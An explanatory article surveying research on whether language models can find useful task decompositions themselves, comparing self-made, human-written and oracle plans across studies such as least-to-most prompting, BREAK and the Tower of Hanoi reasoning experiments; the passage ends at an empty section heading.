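# Can Language Models Break Hard Problems Down for Themselves?

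## What a decomposition is and how a model's own is compared with a supplied one

Task decomposition means solving a hard problem by splitting it into smaller ones. Programmers do it when they divide a program into functions, and mathematicians do it when they prove a theorem through a series of lemmas. It also helps language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which take in text (the prompt) and write a continuation. A model that fails on a hard problem will often solve it if someone splits the problem first.

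Researchers disagree about whether models can find useful splits on their own. Some think finding the split is the hard part and the rest is fairly easy. Others think models plan tolerably well but make mistakes in carrying out the steps. A more recent view is that current models can do both. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that compare a model's results when it works from its own plan with its results when it works from a plan someone else supplies.

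A *decomposition* is a list, tree or graph of smaller problems whose answers together solve the original problem. A *plan* is a decomposition written as steps to carry out, usually in order. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) uses an example in which Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the problem is to find how many they have together. A useful decomposition consists of two questions: how many apples does Anna have, and how many do they have together? Each takes a single addition, and the second uses the answer to the first.

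If the question about Anna were "How many apples does Elsa have?" instead, the result would still look like a decomposition, but it would be useless. The problem already states Elsa's number, so the question about the total would be as hard as before.

A plan can also fail as a test by helping too much. "Add 2 to 5 to get Anna's 7 apples, then add 5 and 7" splits the problem in the same place as the useful decomposition, but it also gives most of the solution. *Leakage* is any information in a plan beyond how it splits the problem. A model's success with this leaky plan shows only that it can add 5 and 7.

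### Least-to-most prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its reasoning before its answer, usually by including a few worked solutions in the prompt. The model may well break the problem into parts along the way, but it identifies and solves those parts in a single stream of text.

Least-to-most prompting, the method of Zhou and colleagues, separates them. The first prompt contains worked examples of splitting similar problems, followed by the new problem, and the model replies with a list of subproblems. The next prompt contains worked examples of solving subproblems, followed by the easiest one on the list. The experimenters then add the model's answer and the next subproblem to the prompt and send it back. They repeat this until they reach the original problem, which comes last, so the model has all the earlier answers when it solves it. In the apples example, the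 model first works out that Anna has 7, and the prompt for the total includes that answer.

Least-to-most prompting does best where splitting is easy. One task in the paper is to join the last letters of the words in a list, so that "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". The problem is split into growing sublists of one word, then two, then three. On lists of twelve words, least-to-most prompting got 74.0% right and chain-of-thought prompting 31.8%. On school mathematics, the overall advantage was slight. Zhou and colleagues report that the splitting prompt for the letter task was 100% accurate, so the remaining errors must come from carrying out the steps. In most of them, the model drops or doubles a letter while joining.

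People write the worked examples, though. For the SCAN benchmark, where the model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions, the researchers wrote eight examples of how to split a command and fourteen of how to translate one. A new type of problem usually needs new examples, because a prompt that shows how to split word problems is little help with "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" So when a model generates a decomposition "itself", it may be responding to a bare request for a plan, or it may be imitating a pattern that a person worked out for that exact type of problem.

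### Four conditions and two gaps

Experiments on planning draw on four conditions.

| Condition | Who writes the plan | What the model starts from |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attempt | Nobody | The problem alone, with no request for a plan |
| Self-generated decomposition | The model | The problem and a request to split it, with or without worked examples from people |
| Human-written decomposition | A person, for this specific problem | The problem and the person's plan |
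| Oracle decomposition | Someone, or some program, with access to a known correct solution | The problem and a plan derived from that solution or checked against it |

An oracle decomposition is normally unavailable for a new problem, because anyone who could make one would already have the answer. A human-written decomposition only takes a person's time, but it may be wrong, and even a correct one may not be the best for the model. The literature doesn't always distinguish the two. For example, in *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?*, Wei, Lawrie and colleagues (2023) use decompositions written by crowd workers and call this the oracle case.

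Even in the direct attempt, a reasoning model may well split the problem without being asked. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

Every condition has to use the same model and give it the same text limit, number of attempts and tools. Otherwise, gains from extra resources would be attributed to the plan. Zhou and colleagues ran a check of this kind on the twelve-word lists. Their method uses longer prompts than chain of thought, so they gave chain of thought more worked examples, up to eight. Its accuracy reached 38.4%, far below the 74.0% for their method.

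Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a model solves 30% of a set of problems directly, 40% with its own plans and 70% with oracle plans. Making a plan gains it 10 points. The *decomposition gap* is success with the supplied plan minus success with the model's own:

decomposition gap = 70 − 40 = 30 points

The *execution gap* is what still fails when the model has a correct decomposition:

execution gap = 100 − 70 = 30 points

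The numbers do not show that bad planning and bad execution each account for half of the model's failures.

### What the gaps leave mixed together

Leakage raises the oracle score. If 12 of those 70 points came only from intermediate results revealed in the plans, plans without those results would have given 58%, making the decomposition gap 18 points and the execution gap 42. Researchers can estimate leakage, but not from the subtraction alone.

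A poor fit between plan and model has the opposite effect. A correct plan may be too coarse for one model and too detailed for another. In *Is a Question Decomposition Unit All We Need?*, Patel, Mishra and colleagues (2022) decomposed 50 questions from each of eight datasets by hand, which improved the results of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, by about 24%. The decompositions they designed for GPT-3 also helped a much smaller model that answers by copying a span of text from a passage, but they expected that it would have improved more with finer steps, each answerable with a single span.

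A plan that helps people does not reliably help a model either. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), Balepur, Shu and colleagues had models write two plans for each of 300 questions, then measured which plan led to faster and more accurate answers for human users and for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. (An agent is a model that can act through tools, here a calculator and a search engine.) The plan that was better for people was also better for the agent on 57.3% of the mathematics questions and 62.7% of the trivia questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, found that the value of planning depended on the model and on how the plan was represented.

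So a model's score with a human-written plan can understate what it could do with a plan made for it. If a better-fitting plan had raised the invented model's score to 80%, the decomposition gap would be 40 points and the execution gap would be 20.

Real data show how far the decomposition gap depends on the executor, the part of a system that carries out the steps the planner writes. In *BREAK It Down*, Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020) had 64 crowd workers write 83,978 decompositions of questions about databases, images and texts. Much of this line of work builds on that collection. They trained a small neural network on it to write its own decompositions, then ran an early form of the comparison on HotpotQA, a set of trivia questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles. They measured F1, which scores from 0 to 100 how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct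 one.

The system scored 43.3 without decompositions, 49.3 with the network's decompositions, and 52.4 with the human ones, so the gain from planning was 6.0 and the decomposition gap was 3.1. This system used the decompositions only to look up relevant paragraphs, and an ordinary question-answering model then produced the answer. (Running one search for each noun phrase in the question scored 41.2, so more searching does not explain the gain.) A second system used the same decompositions to answer the same questions step by step. It scored 37.7 with the network's decompositions and 44.6 with the human ones, which more than doubled the gap, to 6.9. The decomposition gap therefore depends on the executor as well as the planner.

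An execution gap computed by subtraction also counts different kinds of failure alike. Wei and colleagues examined 50 failures of a model that answered HotpotQA questions by following the crowd workers' decompositions. In 40% of them, an error in an early step spoiled the later ones, and in 18% the error was in the last step. The remaining 42% were not really the model's failures. In one, the model answered "Kevin Pollak" and the answer key had "Kevin Elliot Pollak".

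The same study found that a supplied plan can lose its value for reasons unrelated to its quality. The human decompositions helped when a model had little or no training data for the task, but after a few hundred training examples, models that answered the questions directly did as well or better. Training had made an explicit plan unnecessary for questions of that kind, so the trained models' results alone don't show that decomposition is pointless.

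The comparison can still be informative. A few names in an answer key are unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points, and a result that holds across several executors and several styles of plan is much stronger evidence than a single difference between two scores.

### Resemblance and usefulness

Plans are commonly judged either by how closely they resemble plans that people wrote or by how often they succeed when carried out. Resemblance is easy to measure and needs no executor, which is probably why it is used so often, but it is a poor proxy for success.

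Comparing decompositions is hard partly because a question can have more than one good decomposition. For the question "How many objects other than cylinders are there?", a crowd worker's decomposition in BREAK removes the cylinders and counts what is left. The network that Wolfson and colleagues trained counted all the objects and subtracted the number of cylinders, which also works. When the researchers read through a sample of the network's decompositions, 24% matched the human version exactly, and another 30% differed from it but meant the same thing. A strict comparison would have rejected that 30%, which was more than half of the good decompositions.

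Well-formed subquestions are no better as a sign of a decomposition's quality. In *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020) trained a decomposer without any human-written decompositions. They gathered about 10 million simple questions from the web, paired each hard question with two similar simple ones, and trained a model on these rough matches. A classifier judged 60.9% of the resulting subquestions well formed, against 32.6% for an older system that relied on human annotation and hand-written rules. The two systems' subquestions helped almost equally in answering HotpotQA questions, with F1 scores of 80.1 and 79.8 respectively, compared with 77.0 for the baseline without decompositions.

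The researchers in that paper ran ablations, removing one component at a time, to see where the 3.1-point gain came from. Subquestions without their answers scored 76.9, which is no gain, while answers without the subquestions scored 80.2. The decomposition helped because it led a separate question-answering model to the right sentences, and its wording no longer mattered once that model had found them. Even subquestions picked at random, with names from the original question swapped in where possible, raised the score to 78.4. Nearly half of the benefit was therefore available without a sensible decomposition, and an experiment that didn't test a dummy decomposition would have missed this.

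The same warning applies to more recent work on web agents. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, compared plans from GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, with plans based on expert annotations for 104 tasks on live websites. At first, 60.6% of the human steps had a direct counterpart in the model's plan. When the agent could revise its plan once after getting stuck, the match fell to 56.1%, but the agent completed more subgoals and more tasks. A likely reason is that the revised plans took account of what the website had done. GPT-5-nano also did the matching and judged completion, and humans checked only a subset, so small differences deserve some caution. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) likewise reports that an agent's steps departed from the human reference path even on tasks it completed. Some of the extra steps told the agent to read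 information off the screen, which people do without planning to.

People are also not good at judging which plans will be useful. Balepur and colleagues asked users which of two plans would help them more. The plan most users chose was the more helpful one on 52.0% of the mathematics questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions. For a question about the director Andrew Stanton's notable works, users preferred a plan to look for his "biggest box office hit" over one to look for his "major films". Everyone who followed the "major films" plan answered correctly, but a third of those who followed the preferred plan did not, because searching for a box office hit led to the page for *John Carter*.

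## The view that finding the decomposition is the hard part

The case for this view starts with a test by Zhou and colleagues of least-to-most prompting on GSM8K, a collection of word problems that each take a few steps of arithmetic. Using code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family, they found that the method hardly helped: the model solved 62.39% of the problems, compared with 60.87% for chain of thought. But the researchers also report that the model could solve almost all of the remaining problems once it had a hand-made decomposition.

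Taken at face value, that is a decomposition gap of nearly 38 points and an execution gap close to zero. The model could do the arithmetic in every step and failed only at working out what the steps were. Zhou and colleagues thought this unsurprising, because once people have broken a problem into simpler problems they can solve, they have more or less solved it.

In one example from their prompts, the arithmetic is trivial and nearly all of the difficulty lies in choosing the question. Pam is half as old as Rena, and in ten years Rena will be five years older than Pam. The task is to find Pam's age now. The hand-written decomposition has a single subquestion, which is how much older Rena is than Pam now. The difference between their ages never changes, so Rena is already five years older, and since Pam is half Rena's age, Pam must be 5. Starting with Rena's age in ten years doesn't help.

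The explicit plan in least-to-most prompting also helped more on longer problems. On problems of five or more steps, least-to-most prompting scored 45.23%, against 39.07% for chain of thought, while on two-step problems it scored slightly lower (74.53% against 76.68%). The model still failed on over half of the long problems when it had to write the plan itself.

Many questions in DROP, a reading benchmark, ask for a number that the reader has to work out from a passage, such as how many more Mormons than Muslims live in a certain place. The obvious way to split that question is to find the size of each group and then subtract. On questions about American football, least-to-most prompting scored 73.42% and chain of thought 59.56%. On the other questions, the scores were 82.45% and 74.77%. Those are gains of about 14 and 8 points, compared with 1.5 on GSM8K. Zhou and colleagues suggest the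 gains are larger because most DROP problems are trivial to decompose. If splitting a problem helps a model a lot when the split is obvious and barely helps otherwise, then finding the split looks like the hard part.

Much of this argument, however, depends on the claim about hand-made decompositions, which Zhou and colleagues make only in passing. They don't say how many problems they split or how they split them. They write that the model can "eventually" solve these problems, which suggests some trial and error. A person who knows the right answer and can keep adjusting a plan until the model reaches it will do better than someone who has to write one plan in advance. Some of the failures would probably have gone away with any change to the prompt.

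Another result in the same paper weakens the case further. The researchers wrote a better pair of prompts for GSM8K, with seven hand-made decompositions and four worked solutions, and least-to-most prompting rose to 68.01%. Chain of thought, with the same four problems worked through in its own format, rose to 68.61%. Separate lessons in planning therefore brought no advantage over examples of complete solutions. (Complete solutions also show where to split a problem, so this doesn't make planning unimportant.)

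GSM8K is no longer a hard test. Current models solve nearly all of it without being given a plan, so they have whatever code-davinci-002 lacked in 2022.

### Human plans for eight kinds of question

Patel and colleagues are a better source for figures on human plans because they chose their 50 questions from each dataset at random. Retrying only failed questions can only raise the score, but a random sample also includes questions that a bad plan could cause the model to get wrong. The eight datasets cover reading comprehension, mathematics, science facts and questions that call for some strategy, such as whether mail carriers need several uniforms. The researchers used their intuition to split each question into simpler ones, which GPT-3 answered in order. A calculator did any arithmetic.

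Scores rose on all eight datasets. The F1 score rose from 72.0 to 78.5 on HotpotQA, from 53.0 to 78.2 on DROP, from 63.2 to 84.6 on the strategy questions, and from 31.1 to 82.5 on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics set. The researchers read through the answers and found that the decompositions had corrected more than 60% of GPT-3's errors. The samples are small, though. On the 50 HotpotQA questions, exactly correct answers rose from 70% to 76%, a difference of three questions.

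The gain on MathQA is the largest but the least informative. The dataset comes with a formula for each solution, and the researchers built their decompositions from these formulas. In one problem, a train passes a pole in 6 seconds at 180 kilometres an hour, and the model has to find the train's length. The steps are to multiply 180 by 0.2778, which converts the speed to metres per second, and then to multiply the result by 6. The calculator does both steps. GPT-3 got this problem wrong on its own, but the decomposition left it almost nothing to do. In the terms used here, this is an oracle decomposition with about as much leakage as a decomposition can have.

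The word problems in SVAMP, another of the datasets, have a milder form of the same trouble. In one, Bryan has 56 books on each of 9 shelves, and the question is how many he has in total. Under the human plan, GPT-3 finds the number of books per shelf and the number of shelves, and a calculator multiplies them. So a person chose the operation, and GPT-3 only had to find 56 and 9 in the text. GPT-3 had no calculator in the direct attempt, so some of the improvement must come from the calculator.

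Patel and colleagues also had GPT-3 write decompositions for three of the datasets. RoBERTa, the small model that answers by copying a span of text, carried out the steps, again with the calculator for arithmetic. Patel and colleagues had also tested RoBERTa with human-written decompositions, so GPT-3's can be roughly compared with those.

| Dataset | Direct attempt, then human plans (F1) | Direct attempt, then GPT-3's plans (F1) |
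|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 32.1 → 49.5 | 32.7 → 14.1 |
| DROP | 25.6 → 66.1 | 22.8 → 3.8 |
| SVAMP | 2.0 → 58.0 | 7.4 → 17.4 |

The scores for the direct attempts differ a little, so the two experiments probably didn't use exactly the same questions. Even so, the decomposition gaps are large, at about 35, 62 and 41 points. On HotpotQA and DROP, RoBERTa did much worse with GPT-3's plans than with none.

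A single wrong step spoiled one of GPT-3's plans for DROP. The question was how many yards longer the longest touchdown pass was than the shortest. GPT-3 correctly asked for the two lengths, but then had the calculator return the greater one instead of the difference. A stronger executor might have caught the error, but a calculator can't. The long passages in HotpotQA also left room for very few examples in GPT-3's prompt. The comparison is still some of the best evidence for the view from that period, because the executor was the same and the plans were different. It is unclear how much of this evidence carries over to a better planner, or to an executor that can recover from a bad step.

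### Errors corrected and errors introduced

A plan can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, which a single accuracy score doesn't show. *Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA* (Khan, Kumar BG and colleagues, 2023) measures both effects for questions about images. The *error correction rate* is the share of a model's wrong answers that become right after the model sees a subquestion and its answer, and the *error induction rate* is the share of right answers that become wrong.

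They used a smaller and a larger version of BLIP-2, an open model that answers questions about images. The test set had about 22,000 questions for which people had already written simpler ones. For example, a simpler question for "Can I eat this banana?" is "What colour is the banana?" In the comparison below, BLIP-2 answered the subquestions itself, whether a person or BLIP-2 had written them. The net change follows from the two rates and BLIP-2's accuracy without subquestions, about 78%.

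| BLIP-2 version | Who wrote the subquestion | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | People | 51.5% | 8.4% | +4.8 points |
| Smaller | BLIP-2 | 40.4% | 8.4% | +2.4 points |
| Larger | People | 58.5% | 10.5% | +4.6 points |
| Larger | BLIP-2 | 47.7% | 12.5% | +0.7 points |

The human subquestions corrected about 11 percentage points more of the errors in both versions. The decomposition gap is only 2.4 points for the smaller version and 3.9 for the larger, because the models made errors on just 22% of the questions and subquestions could turn correct answers on the other 78% into wrong ones.

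Khan and colleagues also supplied human answers along with the human subquestions. This raised the total gain over the direct attempt to 9.6 points for the smaller version and 10.8 for the larger, about twice what the human subquestions achieved when BLIP-2 had to answer them. Better answers therefore helped more than better subquestions. This counts against the view, but less than it seems to, because the human answers give away information that the model would otherwise have to get from the image. A model told that the banana is yellow, for example, hardly needs to look at it.

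Further checks show how unclear the effect of a subquestion can be. When the researchers gave the models the human subquestions without answers, accuracy rose by 4.4 and 5.1 points, about as much as when the models answered them. A subquestion seems to work partly as a hint about what matters in the picture. When the researchers scrambled the words of the human subquestions and answers, more than half of the full gain remained. On Winoground, a difficult test of matching captions to images, subquestions from a very small language model raised the larger BLIP-2's accuracy well above chance, although many of the subquestions looked like gibberish.

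On other datasets, splitting every question often did more harm than good. On A-OKVQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, the smaller BLIP-2's own subquestions corrected 7.8% of its wrong answers but made 10.9% of its right ones wrong. Since about half its answers were right at first, its accuracy fell by about 1.5 points overall. Khan and colleagues then had it split only the questions on which it had little confidence in its first answer. With the confidence cut-off that happened to work best, it split about a third of the questions and its accuracy rose by 1.2 points instead. So a model that finds its own decompositions also has to judge when not to split a problem, a difficulty that experiments with supplied plans usually leave out.

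### Why subgoals are valuable and hard to find

Work on planning and learning theory gives the view some deeper support. Suppose a puzzle offers *b* possible moves at every point and its shortest solution takes *d* moves. A search through every sequence of that length has to consider b^d of them. Now suppose someone supplies intermediate positions that cut the solution into *k* equal stretches. The search only has to find one stretch at a time:

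search without subgoals = b^d

search with known subgoals = k × b^(d/k)

If there are 3 possible moves at every point and the solution is 12 moves long, there are 3^12 = 531,441 sequences to search. Searching 3 stretches of 4 moves separately reduces this to 3 × 3^4 = 243. *Planning as Search* (Korf, 1987) is the classic treatment of planning in these quantitative terms.

The formula holds only if the subgoals are evenly spaced along a shortest solution and reaching one never means undoing another. Rubik's Cube breaks the second condition. Korf (1985) pointed out that every known method for the 2 × 2 × 2 version has to disturb parts of the cube that it has already put in place.

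But even imperfect subgoals can shrink the search. If they split the 12 moves into stretches of 2, 2 and 8, the search considers 9 + 9 + 6,561 = 6,579 sequences. If they add a detour, so that each stretch takes 6 moves instead of 4, it considers 3 × 729 = 2,187. Both numbers are around 1% or less of the number without subgoals.

The saving depends on someone already knowing the subgoals, and finding the best ones can be extremely hard. Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) proved this for value iteration, a standard planning method, in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*. Value iteration repeatedly sweeps over all the possible states of a problem. Each sweep carries information about the goal one step further back, so states far from the goal need many sweeps. A shortcut (called an "option") packages a sequence of actions that leads from one state to another, so that information can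 cross that distance in one sweep. The task is to find the smallest set of shortcuts that lets planning finish within a given number of sweeps.

This task is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The proof links it to set cover, a well-known hard problem in which the aim is to choose the fewest groups that together include everyone. Jinnai and colleagues construct a planning problem in which a shortcut from a given position speeds up exactly those states that lead to it, so choosing the fewest shortcuts is the same as choosing the fewest groups.

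Even getting close to the smallest set is hard in general. The researchers' approximation algorithms take more computation than solving the planning problem itself, which an ordinary planner can do in time polynomial in the number of states. So the best way to split up a problem is sometimes harder to find than the solution.

Good shortcuts can be easier to find than the best ones. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a thesis with a chapter on this work, reports that approximate shortcuts sped up planning almost as much as the best ones in simple experiments. In the early 1990s, Knoblock described an algorithm that needs only a problem's definition to produce simplified versions of it by leaving out some of its conditions. A planner solves the simplest version and then restores the details. The algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the best simplification, but it takes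 little computation, and the planner searched much less in Knoblock's experiments.

### What supervised steps do for learning

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) studies what happens when a network sees the correct intermediate results during training as well as the final answers. Its main example is a parity puzzle. The input is a row of 0s and 1s, and only half of the positions matter. The network has to learn whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even, without being told which positions they are.

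With 32 bits, there are about 601 million ways to choose the 16 positions that matter. Because the last bit can flip the answer, a learner that has found 15 of the 16 positions still predicts no better than a coin toss and gets no sign that it is close.

The intermediate results make parity much easier to learn. They give the parity of the relevant bits two at a time, then of those pairs combined, and so on up to the final answer. Each result depends on only two earlier values. To learn the first one, the network has to find the right pair of bits among 496 possible pairs, and the intermediate result shows whether a pair is right.

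Wies and colleagues proved that when a simple recurrent network is given the intermediate results, the number of training updates it needs to learn the puzzle grows only polynomially with the length of the row. Earlier work had proved that without them, the number grows exponentially for ordinary gradient descent. In an experiment with 32 bits, a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, learned the task easily with the intermediate results but had learned nothing without them after more than two million updates. Wies and colleagues also extended the positive result to every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, no efficient learner can learn some of those problems from the final answers alone.

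This result strongly supports the idea that a model can fail because it lacks the steps, but it concerns training. After training, the network receives only the bits and writes the intermediate results itself, so it had lacked a teacher who knew the steps. The intermediate results also reveal which bits matter, which was the secret the network had to learn. Wies and colleagues say it remains unclear which practical tasks need such help.

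### From hard in general to hard for a given model

None of these theorems shows that finding the split is what stops a particular model on a particular problem. Jinnai and colleagues' result is about the best set of shortcuts in the worst case. A model solving a word problem needs only one adequate split, and it has probably seen many problems of the same type in training. The parity puzzle is hard because nothing in the input points to the positions that matter, whereas a word problem contains many clues about how to split it.

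The claim that splitting a problem is nearly the same as solving it is also hard to test. Zhou and colleagues write that people have essentially solved a problem once they have broken it into subproblems that they can solve. Requiring that the subproblems be solvable makes this almost true by definition. If a model fails with a supplied plan, a defender can always reply that the steps were too big and should have been split further. In the train problem from MathQA, the steps end up as single multiplications, and the planner has done everything except the arithmetic. Testing the claim requires fixing the size of the steps before seeing whether the model can carry them out.

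A supplied plan can also help a model whose own plan was fine. In the DROP question about Mormons and Muslims, the model using chain of thought correctly planned to subtract one number from the other, but it mistook the number of Jewish adherents for the number of Muslims. With least-to-most prompting, it found each number separately and got both right, so splitting the problem fixed a reading error. Some of the large gain on DROP must come from cases like this one, which makes the contrast with GSM8K weaker evidence about planning than it seems.

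A more direct test is to read the model's own plans for the problems it gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues did this for 20 failures of least-to-most prompting on DROP. In 4 of them, the decomposition was bad or missing. For example, when the model was asked how many cities a French commander had laid waste to on his way to Constantinople, its only subquestion was the same question in a different word order. In 13, the model had a workable decomposition but got a step wrong, and in the other 3 the answer key was mistaken. DROP problems are easy to split, so we would expect few bad plans there even if the view is right. A count for GSM8K would be more informative, but Zhou and colleagues don't give one.

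## The view that carrying out the steps is the hard part

The last-letter task is the plainest evidence for the opposite view, because the splitting takes no thought. Even with the lists split correctly, the accuracy that Zhou and colleagues measured for least-to-most prompting fell from 94.0% on lists of four words to 74.0% on lists of twelve. (They report the perfect splitting for text-davinci-002, a sibling of the model behind those scores. Its own accuracy fell further, from 94% to 66%, on 100 lists of each length.)

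In 19 of the 20 failures on twelve-word lists that the researchers read, the model made a mistake when joining the letters. The same error occurs with chain-of-thought prompting. Given "pattern, vote, afterwards, solemn", the model followed the right steps and correctly named the last letters as n, e, s and n, but then joined them as "ness" instead of "nesn".

### How small errors add up

A twelve-word list takes 11 joins. Suppose the model gets each join right with probability *p*, whatever happened at the other joins, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of getting through *n* joins is then

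accuracy = p^n

Solving p^11 = 0.74 gives a *p* of about 0.973. The same value comes close to the measured accuracy at the other lengths:

| Words in the list | Joins | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 92.1% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 5 | 87.2% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 7 | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 9 | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| 12 | 11 | 74.0% | 74.0% (used to set *p*) |

So an executor that gets 97% of its steps right, working from a perfect plan, fails on a quarter of the twelve-word lists.

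The formula also implies that the chance of success drops to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is about 23 steps for an executor with 97% accuracy per step, 69 for one with 99%, and 693 for one with 99.9%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, makes the manageable task about ten times longer.

Failures may not all come from steps that were too big. Smaller steps are easier, but there are more of them, so splitting steps can make the whole plan less likely to succeed. Ten independent steps that each succeed 95% of the time will all succeed about 60% of the time. If a planner cuts each step in half, the twenty smaller steps must each succeed about 97.5% of the time to match that. At 97% each, the longer plan succeeds only about 54% of the time.

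Real errors are rarely independent, though. A model may repair a mistake, which raises its success above p^n. If it repairs nine errors out of ten before they do damage, an error rate of 1% per step acts like a rate of 0.1%, and success falls to 50% after 693 steps instead of 69. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) presents a simple model of long runs in which survival depends mainly on such repairs. An early error can also make later ones more likely, which pushes success below p^n. And if the errors cluster in a few runs, more runs finish without any.

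### Tower of Hanoi with the algorithm supplied

The best-known experiment on this question is in Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

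A well-known way to break the puzzle down is to move the top *n* − 1 of the *n* disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and then move the *n* − 1 on top of it. Applying the same rule to each smaller stack eventually leaves only single moves. There are 2^n − 1 of them, so 5 disks take 31 moves, 8 take 255, and 10 take 1,023.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was nearly perfect with 5 disks when it could reason at length before answering. The reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks, and their accuracy soon dropped to about zero. The researchers then put the algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Performance didn't improve, and the models still failed at roughly the same number of disks.

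In the terms used here, an oracle decomposition brought no gain over the direct attempt, and almost all the failure on the larger puzzles fell in the execution gap. One objection is that the models had probably memorised the Tower of Hanoi algorithm, so the prompt gave them no new information. Shojaee and colleagues therefore repeated the test on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding and jumping. It needs far fewer moves (24 for four checkers of each colour), and supplying the algorithm made no meaningful difference there either.

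The algorithm gives the model a rule for finding the moves, not the moves themselves, so the model still has some thinking to do. It has to work out each move and keep track of where every disk is, but it doesn't have to figure out how to split the problem.

### The replies, and what survives them

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, objected that the models ran out of room to write their answers. Models write in tokens, short pieces of text, and the Apple experiments allowed at most 64,000 of them. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for 13 disks no longer fits. But the solution for 8 disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. The comment's first version had estimated that much smaller puzzles would exceed the limit, on the mistaken assumption that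 models rewrote the full list of moves at every step.

Lawsen's fallback argument is that models stop early to keep their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. This surely accounts for some failures on very large puzzles, and the revised Apple paper drops all puzzles with more than 12 disks. But it explains poorly the failures on 8-disk puzzles, where the first failure typically came around move 40 of 255.

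Another objection, that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, was correct. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the condition for a solution to exist: the boat must hold at least four people, or there must be no more than 2*k* − 1 pairs for a boat that holds *k*. A boat for three can therefore take at most five pairs across. The original experiment used that boat for six or more pairs and counted these unsolvable puzzles as failures by the models. The revision removes those cases. The models mostly failed from three pairs (11 moves) onwards anyway, but nobody gave them an algorithm for this puzzle, so they may have failed at planning rather than at carrying out the steps.

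Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves themselves. The models did very well, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give reliable figures. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning. They may be right, but whether a model reproduces the decomposition from its training data or works it out hardly matters for the question here. A model that can write the correct program but can't list the moves has broken the problem down correctly and failed at carrying out the steps, which a computer can do by running the program.

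The supplied-algorithm result therefore still holds for puzzles of moderate size, but the impossible crossings and the longest lists no longer count as evidence. The conclusion that reasoning itself "collapses" is much weaker, because small errors could accumulate and produce the same scores.

A constant error rate per move can't fully explain why accuracy falls on longer puzzles. At a constant rate, a model that solves 97% of the 31-move puzzles should still solve 78% of the 255-move puzzles, but the measured drop was far steeper. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) suggests that a model's attention mechanism, which picks out the earlier tokens that matter for the next one, is always slightly off. On a repetitive task the same small inaccuracy recurs at every token, so the errors tend to add up instead of cancelling out. The model writes a wrong token once the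 total crosses a threshold.

Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate *r* and the number of wrong directions in which the errors can push the output. With two such directions, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²))

where *c* is the length of the task. Because the length is squared, accuracy stays near 100% for a while and then falls quickly. Taking the number of moves as the length and choosing *r* to give 97% at 31 moves, the formula predicts only 5% at 255. (This is an illustration of the curve's shape, not a fit to the Apple data.)

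Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. The formula fitted well in most cases, including some where the prompt supplied the algorithm, and much better than a constant error rate did. But it failed completely on one task, so it can't fully explain the models' errors.

An experiment by Shojaee and colleagues fits this account too. Models normally pick each token partly at random, and some critics thought that a longer list fails more often because it gives more chances for a random pick to be wrong. When the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely token, it still collapsed at 8 disks. It did slightly better with the usual randomness, solving 18.2% of those puzzles. The errors must therefore come from the model's own calculations.

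Slips alone don't easily explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. If the only problem were a constant chance of a slip, the first error should come at about the same place in both. Models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, despite having plenty of room left. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), which gave models arithmetic procedures of increasing length, found that errors on long procedures came mainly from leaving steps out, and less from getting the arithmetic wrong. That is still a failure of execution, but making each step more accurate wouldn't necessarily fix it, because the model would also have to keep going through all the steps.

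### A long task with nothing to plan

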